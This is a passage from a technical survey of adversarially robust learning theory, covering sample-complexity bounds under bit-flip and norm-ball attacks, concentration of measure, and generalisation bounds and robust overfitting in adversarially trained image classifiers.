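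For learners restricted to linear classifiers, robustness increases the number of examples needed by much the same amount as in the Gaussian problem. When τ and the attack radius r are both of order D^(−1/4), these learners need at least of order √D/log D examples, and when r exceeds 3τ, no linear classifier has a small robust risk. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes the effect of every attack with r below 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

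For instance, let D = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, so that each coordinate agrees with the pattern 60% of the time. One training example is enough for an ordinary error below 0.01%. Linear classifiers fail at a radius of 0.3, while rounding gives the same error at 0.99. The perturbation sets at 0.99 are far larger, but those around different inputs still do not overlap, so rounding recovers the original input exactly. Gaussian inputs have no such gaps between them.

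### Experiments from 2018

Schmidt and colleagues proposed the two models to explain why adversarial training generalised well on MNIST but poorly on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it had reached about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, a network fitted the training images almost perfectly under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images, the best published figure at the time. Its accuracy on clean test images was 87%.

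They then trained networks on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, the networks needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same ordinary accuracy. SVHN was large enough to show ordinary accuracy levelling off well before robust accuracy did. For almost every test radius, the networks trained at the largest radius were the most robust.

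MNIST images are nearly black and white, so under the binary model, rounding their pixels should help. Replacing the first layer of the network with a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed. At a radius of 0.1, it gave nearly the best robustness then known, even without adversarial training. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

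These experiments tested particular networks against a particular gradient attack, so they cannot distinguish a shortage of data from a poor choice of learner. In the thresholding result, for example, a different architecture reduced the amount of data needed.

### Why the worst-case bound still holds

The 2026 theorems show that robust learning needs at most on the order of d/ε examples in the realisable setting, whatever the perturbation set. Hanneke and Shaeiri call this particularly striking given that Schmidt and colleagues had found that robust learning needs extra examples. The two results are compatible because they compare different things.

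Halfspaces in D dimensions have d = D + 1. For D = 3,072 and ε = 1%, d/ε is about 307,000, even with the constant set to 1. On the Gaussian classes in the table, ordinary learning takes one example and robust learning takes five. Both numbers are far below the worst-case bound, so the attacker can multiply the requirement by five, or by 71 in ten million dimensions, without coming near it. (The Gaussian problem is not exactly realisable, but its lowest robust risk is so close to zero that Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic bound gives practically the same figure.)

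Schmidt and colleagues' result is consistent with the worst-case bound for halfspaces. Their problem needs at most of order r²√D examples, and only a distribution on which robust learning needs many more than D/ε would contradict the bound. The bound is the same with and without an attacker because ordinary learning already needs of order D/ε examples on some other distribution, and no attack can increase the number needed in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

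The lower bound for Gaussian data applies to every rule that turns a sample into a classifier, including the majority vote used by the voting learners.

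## Flipped bits, and what counts as an error when the true label can change

The robust loss assumes that no admissible change alters an input's true label. If a change does alter it, the loss counts the correct label for the altered input as an error. The threshold at 0.5 therefore has a robust risk of 2r, even though it labels every point on the interval correctly.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions of a successful attack. Let c(x) be the true label of x and h(x) the classifier's label. Replacing x with some z in U(x) succeeds

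- under the corrupted-input definition if h(z) ≠ c(x)
- under the prediction-change definition if h(z) ≠ h(x)
- under the error-region definition if h(z) ≠ c(z)

The corrupted-input risk is the robust risk used in the earlier sections. The table gives all three risks for the interval, where the true label changes at 0.5 and the attacker can move x by up to 0.05.

| Classifier | Corrupted-input risk | Prediction-change risk | Error-region risk |
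|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Threshold at 0.6 | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Label 1 everywhere | 50% | 0% | 55% |

The error region is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the error-region risk is the probability that an input lies within the attacker's reach of it. The classifier with its threshold at 0.6 is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6, and the attacker can move an input into that interval from anywhere between 0.45 and 0.65. The error-region risk is zero for a perfect classifier but can exceed the corrupted-input risk for an imperfect one.

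If no admissible change alters the true label, the corrupted-input and error-region risks are equal. If the classifier also labels all the original inputs correctly, all three risks are equal.

### Choosing a definition

The corrupted-input definition suits faint changes to photographs, which do not change the true label. A learner can compute this loss from the labels in the training data. The prediction-change definition needs no true labels, so it can measure stability on unlabelled data, but a constant classifier gets a perfect score. The error-region definition suits problems in which many inputs lie close to the true boundary, but it requires the true labels of the altered inputs.

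Even for images, the choice depends on the data and the radius. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, notes that CIFAR-10 classes such as boats and dogs are well separated, but a few strokes could turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, applied four changes to a photograph of a rose hip, each with a maximum-norm size of 240 grey levels. Noise, blur and stronger colours left it a rose hip, but the fourth change turned it into an image of another class. A classifier robust on the whole ball would mislabel that image. They therefore keep the corrupted-input definition but shrink the perturbation set in directions towards training images of other classes.

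The corrupted-input definition can also hide a weakness. Suppose a message is spam if 10 features are all present, but a filter flags it only if 30 others are present too. Each feature is present with probability 1/2, and the attacker can change five. The corrupted-input risk is about 0.1%, because the attacker can rarely make the filter flag an honest message. The error-region risk is 62%, because that is how often the attacker can add whichever of the 10 features are missing and so produce real spam that the filter misses. Diochnos and colleagues found this pattern with a standard learning algorithm, which tends to keep too many features when the true rule has few.

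### One flipped bit can be too many

From here on, an input consists of D bits, the attacker can flip up to b of them, and "risk" means error-region risk. The true labelling function has zero risk at every b, so the attacker cannot raise the best achievable risk, and the only question is how much data a learner needs.

Without assumptions about the distribution, a learner's risk under attack may stay high however much training data it has. Suppose the true label is given by one of two rules: it is always the input's first bit, or always its second. Suppose also that these two bits are equal in every input that occurs. All training examples then fit both rules. If the attacker flips the first bit, the rules disagree, so any label the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. If a fair coin toss decides which rule is true, every learner has an expected risk under attack of at least 1/2,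 while its ordinary error can be zero.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) extended this to all nontrivial classes in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. A class is trivial if it has at most two functions and they differ on every input. For any other class, there are distributions on which no polynomial number of examples is enough, even for b = 1.

The bounds for voting learners, which do not depend on the perturbation set, cover only corrupted-input risk. In the example, suppose the first two bits are 00 or 11 with equal probability. The attacker can turn either into 01, so every classifier has a corrupted-input risk of at least 1/2. A constant classifier achieves this minimum without any data.

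### A budget of order log D

Gourdeau and colleagues therefore restrict the distribution. They assume that flipping one bit of an input changes its probability by at most a constant factor α, a condition called log-Lipschitz. The uniform distribution satisfies it with α = 1, and independent bits that are slightly biased satisfy it with a larger α. The example with two equal bits violates it, because flipping one of them gives an input with probability zero.

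Their main class consists of monotone conjunctions, which are ANDs of unnegated bits, such as "bits 1, 5 and 8 are all 1". They prove two results about this class:

- If b is at most a constant times log D, a number of examples polynomial in D, 1/ε and 1/δ is enough under every log-Lipschitz distribution with a fixed α.
- If b grows faster than log D, no polynomial number is enough, even under the uniform distribution.

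Flipping a few bits can move an input into a tiny error region. Suppose the true label is the AND of 20 bits, all inputs are equally likely, and the classifier always answers 0. It errs only when all 20 bits are 1, about once in a million inputs, so a test on 10,000 clean inputs would very probably find no errors. An attacker who can flip up to b bits can reach an error whenever at most b of the 20 bits are 0, by changing those bits to 1.

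| Budget b | Risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 2.1% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 12 | 87% |

An AND of L bits is true with probability 2^(−L), so a learner with far fewer than 2^L examples will probably never see a positive one. But a typical input already has about half of those bits set to 1, so an attacker needs only about L/2 flips to make the AND true. Against a budget of b flips, the learner must therefore detect ANDs of length 2b, which takes on the order of 4^b examples. This number is D² when b = log2 D, but it grows faster than any polynomial in D when b = (log2 D)².

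*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) made the lower bound explicit. For every κ below 2 and large enough D, every learner needs at least 2^(κb) examples under the uniform distribution. The proof takes two ANDs of 2b bits each, with no bits in common, and picks one at random as the true function.

1. With up to about 0.35 · 4^b examples, there is at least an even chance that both ANDs are false on the whole sample. All labels are then 0 whichever AND is the truth.
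2. On at least about half of all inputs, the attacker can make one AND true while the other stays false.
3. The classifier's label at such a point is wrong for one of the two possible truths, so its risks under the two add up to at least about 1/2.
4. The average risk is therefore at least about 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8.

| Budget b | Sample size up to which the expected risk can stay above 12% |
|---|---|
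| 5 | 354 |
| 10 | 363,000 |
| 20 | 380 billion |

For D = 100, ordinary learning of monotone conjunctions to an error of 10% with 95% confidence takes at most 724 examples.

The upper bound relies on ordinary learning with a very small target error. The standard algorithm starts with the AND of all D bits and drops every bit that is 0 in some positive example, so it never drops a bit that belongs to the true AND. Under the uniform distribution, let L be the larger of 4b and 16 ln(1/ε).

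If the true AND uses at most L bits, any incorrect AND that the algorithm returns has an ordinary error of at least 2^(−L−1). With a target error below this, the algorithm must find the true AND exactly, so the attacker has no error region to reach. If the true AND uses more than L bits, the classifier can be wrong only where all of those bits are 1. A typical input has at least 2b zeros among those bits, and the probability that it has b or fewer is below ε.

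For b = log2 D, this takes on the order of D^5 examples, while the lower bound is of order D². With D = 1,024 and ε = 0.1, these are about 10^15 and 363,000. The theorem therefore identifies the threshold between polynomial and larger sample sizes, but is little help in estimating how many examples a learner needs in practice.

### Decision lists

A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the label. In a k-decision list, each rule tests at most k bits, as in "if the message mentions an invoice and the sender is known, accept it". Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for every fixed k, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn k-decision lists robustly against log D flips under log-Lipschitz distributions. Every monotone conjunction is a 1-decision list, so the exponential lower bound applies to decision lists too.

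The proof divides the error region into pieces, one for each pair of a rule in the true list and a rule in the learned list. Each piece contains the inputs whose true label comes from the first rule and whose predicted label comes from the second. These are the inputs that satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause requires at least one of up to k single-bit conditions to hold.

If many of the clauses share no bits with one another, a typical input violates a constant share of them, which is more than b flips can repair. If there are only a few such clauses, the proof goes through all possible values of their bits. Every other clause shares a bit with at least one of them, so fixing those values leaves clauses with at most k − 1 conditions, and the argument repeats.

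Each repetition makes the polynomial much larger. Its degree in 1/ε is of order 8^k (1 + α)^(2k²), which under the uniform distribution is 32 for k = 1 and 16,384 for k = 2. The bound is polynomial only in a formal sense, and Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether a learner designed for robustness could improve it.

They also leave open whether every class that is learnable with polynomially many examples in the ordinary sense is learnable against log D flips under the uniform distribution. All the classes they had studied supported this, but they had not settled the case of halfspaces.

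### Asking about nearby inputs

A learner that can query the true label of any input can identify a monotone conjunction with D queries. It starts from the input in which every bit is 1, sets one bit at a time to 0, and checks whether the label changes. In practice, people may not be able to answer such queries. In an early experiment with handwritten characters, the inputs the algorithm queried often looked meaningless to the people labelling them.

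*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies learners that can ask about inputs near the training examples. Even when a learner can ask for the labels of these inputs, the total number of examples and questions must still grow exponentially with b under the uniform distribution.

A stronger kind of question does help. The learner submits its current classifier and a training example, and an oracle either confirms that the classifier is correct on every input within λ flips of the example or returns such an input that the classifier mislabels. This oracle resembles the attack procedure of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, but it compares the classifier's label with the true label of the altered input.

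If λ is smaller than b, the oracle may be useless. Suppose the only input that occurs is all zeros, and the true function is either the AND of the first b bits or the AND of the first b + 1 bits. Both functions are 0 on every input within λ flips of all zeros, so the learner can't tell them apart by asking the oracle. But the attacker can set the first b bits to 1, which gives an input where the two functions differ. The expected risk is therefore at least 1/2 for any number of examples and questions.

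If λ equals b, conjunctions become easy to learn under every distribution. To learn a monotone conjunction, the learner again starts with the AND of all D bits and removes any bit that is 0 in an input the oracle returns. The learner removes at least one bit for each returned input, and a training example that has passed the check stays correct after later removals. For D = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs at most 724 examples and 824 questions, whatever the budget. Without the oracle, 380 billion examples can be too few when b = 20.

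A larger budget can reduce the number of examples needed. When b = D, the oracle checks the entire input space, so one training example is enough, although the learner may have to ask many questions about it. For other classes, the number of questions can be as high as the number of examples times the Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is infinite for halfspaces on real-valued inputs, so Gourdeau and colleagues limit the attacker's precision in that case.

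### Concentration of measure

The ANDs are an example of a more general geometric fact called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any given set, unless that set is extremely improbable.

Suppose each input consists of D = 10,000 fair coin tosses. The number of ones has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, so about 1% of inputs have 4,884 or fewer. Suppose a classifier errs on exactly those inputs. With 116 flips, an attacker can reach an error from any input with up to 5,000 ones, which is half of all inputs. With 232 flips, the attacker can do so from any input with up to 5,116 ones, which is 99% of inputs. This is a small distance, since two random inputs typically differ in about 5,000 bits.

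No error region of the same probability is harder to reach than the set of inputs with few ones. This set is a Hamming ball, which consists of all inputs within some number of flips of a centre, in this case the all-zeros input. By a classical theorem, Hamming balls grow most slowly among sets of the same probability on the hypercube as the attacker gets more flips. Diochnos and colleagues used this theorem in 2018 to derive that about 1.17√D flips raise any classifier's risk from 1% to 50%, and about 2.34√D flips raise it to 99%.

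| Input dimension D | Flips for a risk of 50% | Share of all bits | Flips for a risk of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 12% | 23 |
| 10,000 | 117 | 1.2% | 234 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,170 | 0.12% | 2,340 |

Reducing the initial error helps little. At D = 10,000, the attacker needs 116 flips to reach an error from half of all inputs if the initial error is 1%, about 240 if it is one in a million, and about 300 if it is one in a billion. The initial error would have to be below about 10^(−23) to keep half of all inputs safe from 500 flips.

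Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every space with this property, including Gaussian inputs with Euclidean distance. For any D independent coordinates, which need not be fair or even binary, they use an inequality due to Michel Talagrand. If the error region has probability p, the share of inputs within b changes of it is at least

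1 − e^(−b²/D) / p

For D = 10,000, p = 1% and b = 300, the general inequality gives 98.8%. It is slightly loose, because the exact result for fair bits gives 99% at 234 flips.

These results show only that damaging changes exist. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time, altering on the order of √D coordinates, when the coordinates are independent and the classifier's initial error is constant. The attack needs only the classifier's answers, the true labels and samples from the distribution.

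### Exponential lower bounds

*Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) uses concentration to prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed. The bound applies if the space is concentrated in this sense and the class contains pairs of functions whose probability of disagreeing takes any chosen value, down to exponentially small ones.

1. Given m examples, choose two functions that disagree with a probability of about 1/(100m). With probability 99%, the sample contains no input on which they disagree.
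2. The learner then cannot know which of the two is true, so for at least one of them its ordinary error is of order 1/m.
3. By concentration, an attacker with a budget of order √(D ln m) can reach that error region from 99% of inputs.
4. A learner that withstands a budget of b therefore needs m to be at least 2^(C·b²/D), for some constant C > 0.

A learner that withstands every budget growing more slowly than D needs a number of examples exponential in D. For a single budget, such as D^0.9, the bound is 2^(C·D^0.8). The bound is uninformative when the budget b is of order √D or less, because the exponent is then at most a constant. The 2^(κb) bound of Gourdeau and colleagues covers much smaller budgets, but only for classes that contain the monotone conjunctions on the hypercube. The result of Diochnos and colleagues also applies to at least half of all halfspaces through the origin when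 inputs are Gaussian.

If the attacker can also delete a small share of the training examples, learning can become impossible at any sample size. When two possible true functions disagree on only a small share of the examples, the attacker can delete all of those, and the learner can't tell which function is correct.

### Where the exponential cost disappears

In some classes, no two functions almost agree. One example is the class of parity functions, whose labels depend on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Under the uniform distribution, two different parities disagree on at least half of all inputs, so each training example rules out any given wrong parity with probability at least 1/2. For D = 100, 106 examples identify the true parity with 95% confidence, and the risk is then zero even if the attacker can flip every bit. Under the corrupted-input definition, a single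 flip makes every classifier's risk at least 1/2, because flipping one relevant bit always changes the true label.

The distribution matters just as much. Gourdeau and colleagues (2019) repeat every bit of an input 2b + 1 times and append the true label as one extra bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from the last bit, but an attacker can flip that bit. A robust learner takes a majority vote over each group of copies, which b flips cannot change, and learns from the recovered bits. For monotone conjunctions of 100 original bits, 724 examples are enough for a risk of 10% at any b. The inputs that occur are far apart, so the distribution is neither log-Lipschitz nor concentrated.

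Under the corrupted-input definition, concentration affects the lowest achievable risk rather than the amount of data needed. Suppose the two true labels are equally common on the hypercube with D = 10,000. Any classifier assigns one of its labels to at least half of all inputs, and about 99% of inputs are within 117 flips of an input in that half. An attacker can therefore cause an error on nearly every input whose true label is the other one, so the robust risk is at least about 49%. A constant classifier, which needs no data, has a robust risk of 50%.

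Diochnos and colleagues state that their bounds do not cover the distributions of images or speech. If no admissible change can turn an image of one class into an image of another, the distribution of images as a whole is not concentrated at that radius. With two equally likely classes, for example, the images within reach of one class make up only half of the distribution. The general theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues then has no consequences for a classifier with an error below 50%. Images might still be concentrated within each class, in which case a small error region in one class could be within reach of most of that class.

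## Deep image classifiers

For a linear classifier, the dual norm gives the exact worst case. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers measure their robustness with attacks. The results often show a large gap in robustness between training and test images. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, once in the ordinary way and once adversarially with a maximum-norm radius of 8 grey levels. They attacked both versions with PGD.

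| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

The gap of zero in the second row has the same cause as the zero gap for thresholds at r = 0.5: the attack succeeds on every image, whether or not it is in the training set. The last row shows the problem that theory has to explain. The network withstands the attack on nearly all training images and fails on most test images. (PGD can miss failures on both sets, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller.)

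As in the experiments of Schmidt and colleagues, additional training images improve accuracy much less under attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the same researchers increased the training set for VGG-16 from 10,000 to 50,000 images. Ordinary accuracy rose from 26% to 63%, but robust accuracy after adversarial training rose only from 12% to 19%.

The gap also depends on the training method. Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of adversarial training for ResNet-18, another convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images with a radius of about 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Two variants, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing (ALP), also penalise differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked versions of the same image. Training accuracy in the table is the published test accuracy plus the published gap.

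| Method | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 74.5% | 49.5% | 25.0 |
| TRADES | 69.3% | 53.2% | 16.1 |
| ALP | 62.5% | 54.1% | 8.4 |

ALP's gap is 16.6 points smaller than that of plain adversarial training, but 12.0 of those points come from lower robust accuracy on the training images. Robust accuracy on the test images improves by only 4.6 points, and accuracy on clean test images falls from 84% to 74%. A small gap is therefore not a good goal in itself. The best methods of 2020 and 2021, which Xiao and colleagues cite, reached robust accuracies of about 80% on training images and 60% on test images.

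### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, continuing after the network fits its training data usually does little harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in 2020 that adversarial training behaves differently. Robust accuracy on test images reaches a peak and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. This pattern, called robust overfitting, occurs on several standard data sets, including SVHN and CIFAR-10, as Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, note. (Voting over several adversarially trained networks might reduce it.)

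Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, plotted robust accuracy during training on CIFAR-10 for radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8 grey levels. Robust overfitting was mild at 2 grey levels and more severe at the larger radii. In a run of 200 passes through the training data, a version of ResNet-18 achieved its best robust test accuracy on pass 108. Beyond 8 grey levels, the decline became smaller again:

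| Training radius in grey levels | Robust test accuracy after 10 passes | Best | Last | Decline in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 |
| 12 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 |
| 16 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 |

As a share of the best accuracy, however, the decline is nearly the same in all three rows, between 10% and 12%. Networks trained at a larger radius have a lower best accuracy, so a similar relative decline amounts to fewer percentage points.

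Wei and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and lorries. These features help to distinguish vehicles from animals, but they also raise the score of the wrong vehicle class. Late in training, the network can reduce its training loss by relying less on them. Wei and colleagues measured this by adding up the similarities between the features behind each pair of classes. With perturbations of up to 8 grey levels, the total fell from 25.6 at the best point to 9.0 at the end of training. With up to 16, it fell from 17.5 to 8.4, so the network had learned fewer shared features before the decline.

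In a simple linear model with three classes, adversarial training above a certain perturbation radius gives the shared features zero weight, even though a positive weight would make the classifier more robust. Soft labels, which give some probability to other classes, raise that radius. This fits the observation that soft labels reduce robust overfitting in real networks. The experiments show that the use of shared features and accuracy decline together, but they do not establish that the first decline causes the second.

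### Why layer-by-layer proofs break down

Many proofs of generalisation bounds for deep networks remove one layer at a time. If the weights of the last layer have norm at most M, and the activation is ReLU, then the Rademacher complexity of the whole class is at most 2M times that of the networks without this layer. Repeating this step reduces the problem to linear classifiers. The argument requires the training inputs to stay fixed while the layers change.

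They do not stay fixed under attack, because the worst perturbation depends on all the layers. Suppose a network has a single input z and two hidden units, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). The original input is 0, and the attacker can move it by up to 1 to make the output as low as possible.

| Output | Worst input z | Values of the hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| −ReLU(z) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| −ReLU(−z) | −1 | 0, 1 |

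The first layer is the same in both networks, but it receives the worst input, which changes when the last layer changes. Removing the last layer would change the worst input again, so the complexity of the remaining network under its own worst attack is the wrong quantity for the next step.

Several researchers avoided this difficulty by bounding a surrogate loss that is easier to analyse. Khim and Loh moved the supremum inside the network, layer by layer, and Yin and colleagues used a convex relaxation for networks with one hidden layer. These surrogates are never smaller than the worst-case loss, so a low value guarantees a low robust risk. But the results do not bound the gap between robust training error and robust test error. In *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2022), Mustafa, Lei and Kloft add that Khim and Loh's surrogate becomes exponentially looser with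 depth.

In 2021, Gao and Wang analysed the loss under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. This loss is never larger than the worst-case loss, so even a perfect bound on it would give no guarantee against stronger attacks.

### One input for two networks

In their 2026 paper, Xiao and colleagues solve the problem with what they call intermediate adversarial examples. Suppose two networks have their highest losses on the same image at different perturbations, z and z′. To compare these two worst-case losses, it is enough to look at one of the perturbations:

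| | Loss at z | Loss at z′ | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If two networks have similar losses at every admissible input, their worst-case losses are also similar. When network A has the higher worst-case loss, and this occurs at perturbation z, network B's loss at z is at most B's worst-case loss. The networks' losses at z therefore differ by at least as much as their worst-case losses do. This argument does not require finding the worst inputs.

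The bound follows by approximating the infinitely many possible networks with a finite collection, known as a cover.

1. For each layer j, choose finitely many weight matrices such that every permitted matrix is within a distance δ_j of one of them.
2. Take any network and replace each layer with the nearest matrix from the collection. For each training image, fix the intermediate adversarial example for the old and new networks.
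3. This example is an admissible perturbation, so its norm is at most B + r, where B is the largest norm of any training image. Replacing the layers one at a time while keeping the example fixed shows that layer j changes the output by at most (B + r) · δ_j times the product of the other layers' norms.
4. Count the networks in the collection. A layer with h² weights needs at most (3M_j/δ_j)^(h²) matrices, where M_j is the limit on its norm. The logarithm of the total count is therefore roughly proportional to the number of weights in the network.
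5. A standard result, Dudley's integral, converts this count into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

For Euclidean attacks, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at most of order

(B + r) · h · √(l log l) · M_1 · M_2 · … · M_l / √m

Here l is the number of layers and h is the width of the widest layer, including the input. M_j is the upper limit on the Frobenius norm of layer j, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For maximum-norm attacks, B and r are measured in the maximum norm, and the bound has an additional factor of √D.

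The radius r enters only in step 3, through the norm of the perturbed image. The perturbation set may contain infinitely many points, but the proof does not depend on how many there are.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (B + r) · M_1 · … · M_l / √m for some data sets and activation functions. Any bound for the whole class must therefore include the norms and depend on r, although it may not need the factors for width and depth. Their example is a network whose layers only multiply numbers, so it behaves like a linear classifier.

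### How the radius enters other bounds

Mustafa and colleagues cover the perturbation set as well as the class of networks. As in tolerant learning, they replace the ball with a finite grid. They then add every grid perturbation of every training image to the sample and apply an ordinary generalisation bound to the enlarged sample. This works if the loss changes at a limited rate as the perturbation changes. The logarithm of the number of grid points is again proportional to D, and the bound depends on the square root of this logarithm, so the extra factor is about √D.

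For linear classifiers under maximum-norm attacks, the radius r affects the bound in two places. It increases the length of the perturbed image from B to at most B + r√D, and it appears inside a logarithm because a larger ball needs more grid points. The method also covers perturbation sets that are not norm balls. Rotating an image slightly can change some pixels from black to white, so a maximum-norm ball would need radius 1 to include the rotated image. But a rotation has only one parameter, its angle, so a one-dimensional grid is enough and the factor of √D from the grid disappears.

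Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, avoid both the extra grid factor and the explicit factor for width. They choose the matrices for each layer so that the approximation works for every admissible input at once, which lets them use the counting method behind one of the best ordinary bounds (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017). Their bound differs from that one only in replacing B with the length of the longest perturbed image. Width appears explicitly only inside a logarithm, but it can still affect the bound through the layer norms, which include the sum of a layer's absolute weights.

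Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use a different technique, which adds small random changes to the weights. If these changes alter the network's margin by at most c at every input, they alter its lowest margin within the perturbation set by at most c too. The ordinary proof then goes through with B + r in place of B. The generalisation gap is at most of order

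(B + r) · l · √(h ln(lh) · Φ) / (γ√m)

where γ is the margin required on the training images, and a small term for the confidence level is left out. Φ is the product of the layers' squared spectral norms, multiplied by the sum over layers of (Frobenius norm / spectral norm)². The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input.

Using spectral norms can make a bound much smaller. Suppose a network has ten layers of width 100, and each layer only rotates its input. Every spectral norm is 1 and every Frobenius norm is 10. The product of the Frobenius norms is 10 billion, while √Φ is about 32. With the width and depth factors included and constants ignored, the PAC-Bayes expression is about 8,300 · (B + r)/(γ√m). The 2026 bound has 4.8 trillion in place of 8,300.

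An earlier PAC-Bayes bound by Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) depended much more strongly on the radius. It covered particular gradient attacks and assumed that the gradient of the loss with respect to the image always had length at least κ. Its complexity included a factor of 1 plus a multiple of r/κ. For three layers with spectral norm 2, r = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, this factor is 561. The gradient is close to zero at images the network classifies with great confidence, so κ may have to be tiny. Xiao and colleagues' 2023 proof does not assume a minimum gradient length, which suggests the factor came from the method of proof rather than the learning problem.

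### Following the training algorithm

The bounds so far cover every network with given norms. Bounds based on algorithmic stability instead depend on how much the trained network can change when one training image is replaced. If the change is always small, the generalisation gap is small.

Training against an attack can move two nearly identical networks further apart. Consider a model with one weight w, an image x = 0, and the loss wx. If the attacker can move x by up to r, the worst-case loss is r|w|. The slope of this loss with respect to w is −r for negative w and r for positive w, so the slope jumps by 2r at zero. Suppose two training runs have reached w = 0.001 and w = −0.001, and the step size multiplied by r is 0.1. One gradient step changes the weights to −0.099 and 0.099, which increases the distance between them from 0.002 to 0.198. Without the attack, the loss on this image would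 be zero and the weights would not change.

These jumps can accumulate over training. In the 2022 stability analysis, robust test accuracy falls as the radius r grows, at a rate between order r√T and order rT for a large number of training steps T. According to the analysis, stopping early or averaging the weights from different stages of training could help because both make training more stable.

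Zhang and colleagues use the same approach to compare training methods. For plain adversarial training, the main term in their bound is proportional to T · (2βr + L), where β measures how quickly the network's gradient changes with the image, and L measures how quickly its output changes with the weights. This term does not shrink as the number of training images, m, grows, even at r = 0. The covering bounds fall to zero in proportion to 1/√m for any class with fixed norms. The stability bound is therefore much too pessimistic for large samples, although it may correctly describe how longer training worsens overfitting.

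### The radius alone changes most bounds very little

Suppose the radius increases from 2 to 8 grey levels while the weights, the margin and the number of training steps stay the same. With pixel values between 0 and 1, B is 1 in the maximum norm, so B + r rises from 1.008 to 1.031, or by 2.3%. The factor of √D does not change. The table compares this increase with those of the other bounds. For bounds that use the Euclidean length of an image, the table assumes a length of about 28, as in the linear example.

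| Bound | How r enters | Increase from 2 to 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | B + r | 2.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2023 | B + r | 2.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2024 | B + r√D | 4.6% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, linear case | B + r√D, and √(log r) | about 13% |
| Zhang and colleagues | term proportional to rT | up to 300% |

(The figure for Mustafa and colleagues uses 50,000 images and assumes that the limit on the sum of a classifier's absolute weights equals its margin.)

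B + r rises by 3.1% from a radius of zero to 8 grey levels, but the measured differences are much larger. The curves of Wei and colleagues show clearly greater robust overfitting at 8 grey levels than at 2. For VGG-19, the gap rises by a factor of 5.6, from 10.45 points with ordinary training and clean images (radius zero) to 58.90 points with adversarial training and attacked images (radius 8 grey levels).

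A factor that changes by 3% cannot explain why the generalisation gap is more than five times as large, even though an upper bound need not grow at the same rate as the quantity it limits. If these bounds contain an explanation, it must lie in the weights or the margins, which also change when the network trains against a stronger attacker.

### Do larger weights explain the gap?

Xiao and colleagues' 2026 experiments include 88 trained networks. In their comparisons of four VGG architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adversarial training consistently produced a larger product of layer norms than ordinary training. It also produced somewhat smaller margins, and both changes increase the bound. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a network needs large weights to fit attacked images, and that these weights make it generalise poorly.

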